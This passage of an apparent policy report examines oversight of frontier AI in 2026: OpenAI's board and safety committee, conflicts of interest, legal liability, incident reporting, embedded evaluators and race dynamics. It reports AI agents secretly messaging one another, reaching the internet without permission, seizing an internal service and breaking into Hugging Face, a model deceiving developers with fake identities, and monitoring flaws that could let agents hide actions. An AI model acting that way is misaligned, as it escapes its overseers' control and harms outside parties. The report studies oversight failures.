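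The SSC could have halted the release but did not. There is no public record of whether it voted, what evidence it saw or whether any member objected. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, names a board, committee or executive that approved it. Christiano had apparently not yet joined the SSC.

By then, one important choice may have been hard to reverse. Critics suspect that Astra became harder to monitor because OpenAI used recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking internally before it writes anything. OpenAI says the loss of monitorability is mostly or entirely unrelated to the technique. If the critics are right, someone accepted that trade-off long before the release review, when it would have been much easier to reverse.

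AISI published more results on 28 September. In simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did, sometimes using fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI had turned off OpenAI's cyber filters for these tests, according to The Next Web, and the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. A committee deciding on 3 September would have wanted to see these findings, though they don't prove that OpenAI should have waited.

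### Directors with something to lose

Besides the overlap between OpenAI's two boards, Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has invested in companies that are OpenAI's partners or suppliers, including the fusion energy company Helion.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots with OpenAI's models.
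- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a large OpenAI customer.
- Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince run companies, Nubank and BNY, that are OpenAI customers.

These ties do not all favour a quick release, since customers may want a reliable model more than an early one, and Poe also sells access to OpenAI's competitors. But D'Angelo is on the SSC, where he helps decide when his own company can buy a new model.

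Kolter isn't on the list, but he co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models for weaknesses and worked with OpenAI on evaluating Astra. If he still has a stake in Gray Swan, the committee may be relying on the work of a company its chair partly owns.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require most of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Altman is the only director who is also an executive, so OpenAI meets the requirement if independence only means not being an executive. Fewer directors would qualify if the definition also excluded those with significant business ties. OpenAI could reduce conflicts of interest by having directors recuse themselves from decisions that affect their own companies, and by disclosing when they do.

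The Foundation itself has a conflict of interest, because its stake in OpenAI, worth nearly $200 billion in September, pays for its grants. A delay that reduced the company's value by 1 per cent would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to spend in a year. Even a director with no personal stake could sincerely believe that releasing a model soon would pay for more medical research.

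A share offering adds to this pressure by making the financial cost of a delay public. Bad news about a model could reduce how much OpenAI raises in its planned offering and how much employees' shares are worth. In 2023, a much smaller sale of staff shares gave employees a reason to want Altman back.

Anthropic offers some evidence the other way. It postponed a training run that was due to start in November, the month its shares began trading. Its founders can outvote investors who dislike the delay but cannot stop customers or staff from leaving, so the decision may still be expensive.

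### Who can take directors to court?

Directors might resist these pressures if they feared a lawsuit for giving in. At a Delaware public benefit corporation, stockholders who sue over how directors balanced profit against the public purpose must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed, they need either 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. When investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, 2 per cent was worth about $17 billion. Anthropic is now listed, so $2 million is enough there, and such a suit is much easier to bring than it was before the company went public. But people who own $2 million of Anthropic shares may be more likely to complain that the company was too cautious than that it was not cautious enough.

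OpenAI's Foundation owns far more than 2 per cent of the company, so it could sue the company's directors. But nine of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the board it would be suing. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are more plausible enforcers, because they supervise charities on the public's behalf and don't profit from a release.

Musk tried a third route, a lawsuit. He had helped fund OpenAI in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing the charity". The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

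Stockholders of any Delaware company can also sue on its behalf when directors fail to supervise it. Three cases show what the courts require:

- **Caremark (1996).** A healthcare company paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. The court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. It also warned that plaintiffs would find such cases extremely hard to win.
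- **Marchand (2019).** Listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. The company's board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, although managers had received warnings. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because directors must make an effort to monitor a risk that is "mission critical".
- **Boeing (2021).** Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The court let stockholders sue because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had allegedly treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

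Directors can therefore be liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for monitoring a central risk, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignored its warnings. Safety is surely mission critical for a company whose models can break into other people's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees for safety, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that those committees had ignored warnings.

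Neither test would necessarily have stopped Astra. Directors who read AISI's caveats, questioned the staff and then approved the release in good faith would probably be safe in court, even if the release went badly. Delaware judges have been reluctant to punish directors for taking lawful business risks, even foolish ones. The cases give boards a strong reason to hold meetings about safety and keep minutes, but a much weaker reason to block a release. Any damages would go to the company, not to the people its model had harmed.

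California law requires large developers to obey their own published frameworks, which makes it somewhat easier to argue that a reckless release was illegal. But the framework OpenAI wrote to meet that law is weaker than its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain notes that it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level. A plaintiff who proved that OpenAI had broken that commitment might therefore still fail to show that it had broken the law.

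### A public record of decisions

OpenAI had to publish its first annual report on its mission by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in the report when the SSC had delayed a model or demanded safeguards, and whether the committee had taken part in decisions leading up to the attack on Hugging Face. It also asked how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts of interest, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

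A short record of each major decision would be even more useful. It would give the date, the executives' recommendation, the cost of waiting, who had the final vote, who abstained because of a conflict of interest and which tests were unfinished. Companies could withhold technical details that might help an attacker and publish the rest a few months later. Anthropic could publish such records for both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

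The most informative entry would be a case where executives wanted to release a valuable model, the directors refused, and the refusal held. One such case would be better evidence of the board's independence than any number of pauses that executives chose themselves. Even if several years of records contained no such case, the directors might still have been deterring bad proposals. To check, an outside reviewer could look at what executives planned before consulting the board and how often they changed those plans.

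## Who learns of a danger in time to act?

Even expert, independent directors can't act on a danger if nobody tells them about it. In 2026, some OpenAI staff saw the company's agents accessing the internet without permission more than six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The company didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

### The Hugging Face timeline

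Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, so the account of who knew what is largely the company's own.

| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should have been working separately start leaving one another messages on a shared internal service | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through that service | An internal team notices at around this time |
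| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and responders trace it to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff, who advise that stopping the test is not required |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | Incident responders, though their leaders do not grasp that agents are working together |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs | Staff; it is unclear who approved the restart |
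| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but nobody has yet connected it to OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | After a new alarm, OpenAI links its agents to the attack | OpenAI's staff and executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI reveals the signs it had seen in May and June | The public |

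The staff who let the test continue on 27 June had some excuse, because people who test a model's hacking ability expect to see hacking. That excuse was much weaker on 7 July, two days after responders found agents in control of an internal service. OpenAI has conceded that it could have reacted sooner (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

Waiting also made the model more dangerous. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents could still exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for bypassing their restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

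Executives had received a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. The quoted passage does not show that they knew about the escapes in May and June.

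The SSC's role is not publicly known. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, after the attack was over, it said the SSC was overseeing the review. OpenAI needs a better reporting line if nobody had told the committee, but one would not have helped if the committee knew and let the tests resume.

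OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out if Hugging Face had kept quiet. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face passwords and keys that its agents had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

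### How governments found out

Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, citing Reuters, reports that the FBI knew of the break-in before OpenAI understood its own role in it. But the victim could not have told the FBI what OpenAI's staff had seen in May.

Congress had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. In a letter, Representative Casar's office used those disclosures to work out that the intrusion had happened days before OpenAI noticed it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the decisions of May and June, when stopping would have been easiest. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained that OpenAI might have limited the audit.

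State attorneys general can compel companies to disclose more. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others told the company to preserve its documents. In November California sued, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

Australia's government apparently waited longer to learn of an incident that affected it. An AI agent gained access to a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government received notice in September, at least two months later. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' activity and notifying organisations they affected. Such a review can find an intrusion long after it happened. California's reporting law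 would not have helped Australia much, because it requires companies to report to a Californian office but not to foreign governments.

### What the law makes companies report

California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the developer discovers it. If OpenAI discovered this one on 20 July, it had until 4 August to report it, but it disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference either. A legal duty to report would have helped only if it had covered the earlier escapes.

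On 8 May an agent tried to reach the internet because it could not finish a spreadsheet without some online files. This probably would not have counted as a critical incident in California. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A company lawyer could easily argue that the agent's attempt did not qualify.

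Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the damage, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes. They are more likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, because OpenAI also sells a version of it.

Aviation has a way to collect warnings before anybody gets hurt. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. AI developers could report escapes to a similar body, but they would have more to lose than pilots because there are so few frontier companies that readers could often guess which one had filed a report.

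The Super Intelligence Force could ask for such reports without waiting for Congress. In October its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so it is already looking beyond incidents that injure people. But the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and companies cannot tell from the warning how many hours count as a delay.

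### Staff who speak up

OpenAI's own employees noticed the agents' behaviour in May, so protecting staff who report a danger could bring warnings out much earlier. California's law forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees working on the most serious risks who report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, these employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk. An engineer who found agents leaving each other notes might not have been sure that this qualified.

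Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report filed on 26 May might not have reached the directors until late August, which would have been too slow here.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees around the start of October may make others less willing to speak. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email, using access that the company had given her for recruiting and never removed.

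OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and it denies punishing anybody for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports that the company also referred to a further breach of trust that the researchers' statements had left out. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if Korbak's account is accurate, California's protection may not cover him, because METR is a private organisation, not one of the authorities the law lists. Legislators could fix that by protecting staff who talk to an evaluator the company has let in.

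### A direct line to directors

Directors shouldn't have to depend on whistleblowers. Under its new procedures, OpenAI pages staff around the clock about the most severe alarms and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, although the company designed the system knowing what had gone wrong. OpenAI also lists four steps for passing serious incidents up the company, including clearer rules on who may pause or restart work, but none mentions the SSC.

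It would be better to alert a committee of part-time directors only to a short list of events, because they would soon start ignoring alarms if they received every one. For example, if an agent reached the internet without permission or took control of an internal system, staff might have to phone the committee's chair within a day and get the chair's consent before restarting the work. The list should leave no room for judgement, because the on-call staff in June saw the evidence and misjudged it.

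Under that rule, Kolter would have heard about the problem in late May, about 45 days before the attack, and again on 5 July, six days before it. He might still have agreed to the restart on 7 July, but someone outside management would have made the decision, and the public could have asked him to explain it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on computers that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds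 of actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced four larger projects:

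- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

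This is much more than outsiders had a year ago, but less than an employee gets. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise.

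It is less clear how far Anthropic has carried out its own pledge, but METR's review of the company's research speed shows that outsiders have had some access there too.

The evaluators' findings go mostly to OpenAI and the public. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential details from them, but cannot cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's freedom to describe the limits of its work. But Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises findings for the company and the public. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly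 considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

Evaluators working under these terms might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. METR's first project covers OpenAI's largest run, but the model behind the attack was a prototype that a small group of researchers was using. A report published months later would also have come too late. To stop an escape under way, an evaluator needs live access to alarms from every model and permission to call the SSC and a regulator the same day. Companies fear that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors, which is a good reason to keep methods strictly confidential but a poor one for keeping a danger from the company's own directors.

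### Measuring the delay

The most direct test of any of these remedies is the number of days between the first sign of a danger and each decision-maker hearing about it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took 55 days from the first unauthorised internet access to recognise that its agents had attacked another company. The public learned of that first access 92 days after it happened. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it took the SSC to hear of the danger.

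Companies could also run drills in which an outside evaluator plants harmless evidence in a company's logs that an AI model has escaped, without warning the staff on duty, and measures how long the news takes to reach the directors and the government. If reports reached both within a day in repeated drills, the reporting process would deserve some trust. If the news never got past the on-call team, the company would have found the fault without anybody being attacked.

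The number of reports is harder to interpret. A good system for reporting near misses should produce more reports at first, as staff begin to mention things they once kept to themselves, so a low number may only mean that people are afraid. Comparing the reports with incidents that others uncovered would be more informative. If California proves its 80 incidents in court, investigators could check how many of them OpenAI had reported to any authority before the state started asking.

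## Can one company or country slow down alone?

A board that hears of a danger in time can stop its own company, but rival companies can carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the American laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. So far, companies have slowed down alone for weeks at a time. A country with a lead could probably slow down for several months, and perhaps much longer if its rivals make progress partly by copying it.

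### A two-company race

Suppose companies A and B must each choose between holding back for safety and racing ahead. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the incentive. Higher is better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

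Now suppose a regulator fines any company that races. A fine of 1.5 cuts A's payoff from racing to 2.5 if B holds back and to 0.5 if B races, so A does better by holding back whatever B does. Any fine above 1 has this effect, because racing never gains a company more than 1.

The penalty works less well if B is abroad or has refused to join the industry body that imposes it, because B then races. A still prefers to hold back, since 1 is better than 0.5, but it would have got 2 without any fines. The rule has slowed A and given B the lead, so A now has a good reason to lobby against it.

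### When the example misleads

The example assumes that racing doesn't harm the racer, but a company that releases an unsafe model may lose customers or face lawsuits. An expected harm to the company above 1 has the same effect as the fine. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a longer game that includes such harm. Unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round, 2.4 against 1 if the rival is careful and 2 against 0.6 if it isn't. However, the company that wins the final prize of 100 may also suffer a setback because of the risks it took along the way.

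A catastrophe that hurts everyone changes the incentives differently. Suppose the risk lowers each company's payoff by 1.5 on average if either company races, and by the same amount if both do. A should then hold back as long as B does, because racing would reduce its payoff from 3 to 2.5. But if B races, A can't prevent the harm, so it should race too and get 0.5 instead of −0.5. The companies could therefore both keep holding back or both keep racing, depending on whether they trust each other.

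Companies also compete repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races from then on. A company that races first gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, so holding back is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above 50%. This only works if companies can see each other racing, and it fails if one victory ends the competition.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, applied similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to build superintelligence. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They found four possible situations:

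- Both states pause because they fear a catastrophe more than they value winning.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will race.
- The leader pauses, and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

A joint pause becomes easier if winning the race brings a smaller advantage, or if neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It makes a good case that racing isn't always in a state's interest, but it can't show which of the four situations the United States and China are in. The authors cite open letters and opinion polls as signs of growing fear, but the outcome in their model depends on what governments believe.

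### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about competitors

Both companies have changed their safety frameworks to account for less careful rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own strict safeguards would prevent less harm.

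Rodriguez sums up the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which leaves out the conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the other release has really changed the risk, judge that relaxing its own rules would not add meaningfully to that risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. Even so, OpenAI could end up lowering its standards to just above those of the least careful developer.

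Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It still expects to delay if the danger is serious and it has a significant lead.

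This is a reasonable response to the incentives in the two-company example, but it makes Anthropic least likely to stop when the race is closest, which is when companies have the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic still delayed its next training run by at least six weeks in November, which shows that a company can do more than it has promised, though outsiders can't count on that.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

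On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. Chief executives and chief scientists signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company.

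In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

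The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the developers' letter as arguing that no single company or country can slow things down alone. The letter is strong evidence that people inside the companies are worried about automated research, but weaker evidence that their companies can't slow down alone, since some of the signatories run them.

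### Amodei's plan

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on safety.

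Under Amodei's plan, each company would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance, with government help where antitrust law prevents such agreements. Amodei thinks regulation would work best because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But laws take time, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

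The last step is cooperation with China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the US-Soviet talks that capped long-range missiles. The columnist objects that satellites could count missiles but cannot measure how fast an AI is improving itself.

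Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop its companies copying American models. The columnist says he is in effect assuming that the laggard will race, and argues that in the model by Roussel and colleagues only a greater fear of catastrophe would make it stop. That may be right, but restricting chips could still give the leader more time while the laggard decides whether to race.

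In November Amodei added an outline for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. A review of that essay by thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. The fear that China would win doesn't apply to a pause that China has joined, but Amodei's other reasons against pausing, that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely, would still apply.

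Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier AI development. Musk also endorsed the idea, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not slow development. The American Conservative objects that the whole plan would create a cartel of established companies.

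### The case against slowing down

President Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China. In September he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He wrote that the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that could bankrupt them. He expects AI and data centres to do more for economic development than oil or the internet, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*.

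In a speech in Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that people had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully. News organisations disagree about what he rejected in that speech. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed any "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed any "robust regulation", a position that would also rule out strong American laws.

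House Speaker Mike Johnson makes a similar argument. He told CNN that the United States would lose to China if Congress rushed to regulate, and that he would prefer technology companies to lead on safety. David Sacks, who advises Trump, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He thought they might also want to avoid lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack.

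Sacks is right that no law stops a company from pausing, but the main difficulty is that a company that pauses can fall behind one that doesn't. Trump's argument against America slowing down alone is strongest if the race is close and the winner gains lasting power. It is much weaker against an agreement that also binds China.

Mark Zuckerberg argues that each company already has enough reason to be careful. He says people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, companies are liable for harm, and trust will increasingly decide which models succeed. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking rivals to do the same. Zuckerberg called this "clearly the right thing for people and for us". He also said that Meta had committed most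 of its computing power to products for people instead of a race towards recursive self-improvement, and suggested that other laboratories do the same.

This matches the version of the two-company example in which racing hurts the racer. The argument is convincing for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files, but less so for a model that helps one customer harm strangers, or that escapes before it has any customers. Meta itself had a problem of this kind when its Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during an outside test, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*.

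In August Meta had also argued that any policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead. This is consistent with Meta delaying Muse for longer, because other American companies kept going, but it suggests that the lead is very fragile. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use, likewise urged those companies to "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

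### How long would a lead last?

A single company's lead over its American rivals may last only weeks. When the government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, which officials thought had similar abilities, according to Fortune. If Anthropic had held its models back voluntarily, a rival with a comparable model could soon have taken its customers.

China is further behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts the gap at about six to seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so ChinaTalk's more recent figure is probably the better guide to how far they trail now. Once an open-weight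 model is comparable to a company's own, the company can no longer keep those capabilities from criminals by holding its model back.

America's lead over China can be used to estimate roughly how long all American developers could slow down together. The table is based on an assumed lead of 6.5 months and shows each country's rate of progress relative to its present rate. "Delay gained" is how much later the Americans reach a given level of ability than they would have without slowing down.

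| American pace | Chinese pace | China draws level after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Unchanged | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half speed | Unchanged | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half speed | Three-quarters speed | 26 months | 13 months |

If China keeps its present speed, the United States can't delay by more than its lead without falling behind, however gently it slows down. That lead is well short of Amodei's "extra year or two". If halving the American pace also cut China's by a quarter, the delay could be just over a year. These are upper limits, because no government would deliberately use up its whole lead. But slowing down for a month would use up at most about a sixth of the lead, so Meta's warning looks exaggerated.

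The most important unknown is therefore how far China's pace depends on America's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride behind the leader to save energy. The developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, buy the same training material more cheaply, and benefit from leaks and theft. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. When American companies hold new models back for longer, Chinese companies also have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap might stay the same or even widen.

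Limiting American companies' computing power would take away more of the lead but probably not all of it, according to ChinaTalk, because each step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If the next step took four times as much, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose only half a step.

Automated research could make all these estimates too optimistic. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A month's pause today would put a developer roughly a month behind, but it would put them several months behind if a rival's AI could do all the research and kept improving. China's chip shortage would limit this danger from abroad. American competitors have no such shortage, so a company pausing alone would feel the effect before a country would.

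### Who can hold back whom

| Decision venue | Developers it can hold back | Developers that can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A company's board | Its own company | Everyone else |
| An American industry body | Its members | Companies that refuse to join, and probably all Chinese ones |
| The US government | All developers in the United States, and some abroad through chip controls | Foreign developers with enough chips of their own |
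| An agreement between the United States and China | Developers in both countries | Developers elsewhere, and secret projects |

None of these venues can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The US government can also restrict AI development outside its borders. Its November limits on remote access to chips would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences before providing advanced chips to certain customers, according to Business Standard. But this power weakens as China makes more of its own chips. For now, an American law could slow most frontier AI development for several months without China's consent, but a slowdown of several years would almost certainly need China to take part.

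Anthropic's delay is a small test of whether restraint by one company spreads. If OpenAI, Google and Meta also slow down, or if Anthropic keeps its customers and staff, racing has less of an advantage than the two-company example suggests. If its rivals use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, the case for a common rule becomes stronger. Six weeks is too short to learn much about China. A better test would compare the gap between Chinese and American models before and after American companies start holding models back for several months. If the gap stayed at six or seven months, Chinese developers would be slowing down with the Americans. If it shrank by about as long as the Americans had waited, ChinaTalk's argument would be wrong.

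An agreement with China would depend mainly on how quickly each side could catch the other cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and compares it with the expected value of breaking it. Suppose that winning the race is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and an uncontrolled race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side detects a violation at once, the cheater has about an even chance of winning, and cheating is worth 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. If late detection gives the cheater a long head start and raises that chance to 90 per cent, cheating is worth 1.44. With those numbers, a government should keep the agreement only if its chance of winning by cheating is below 62.5 per cent.

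## Who has the right to decide?

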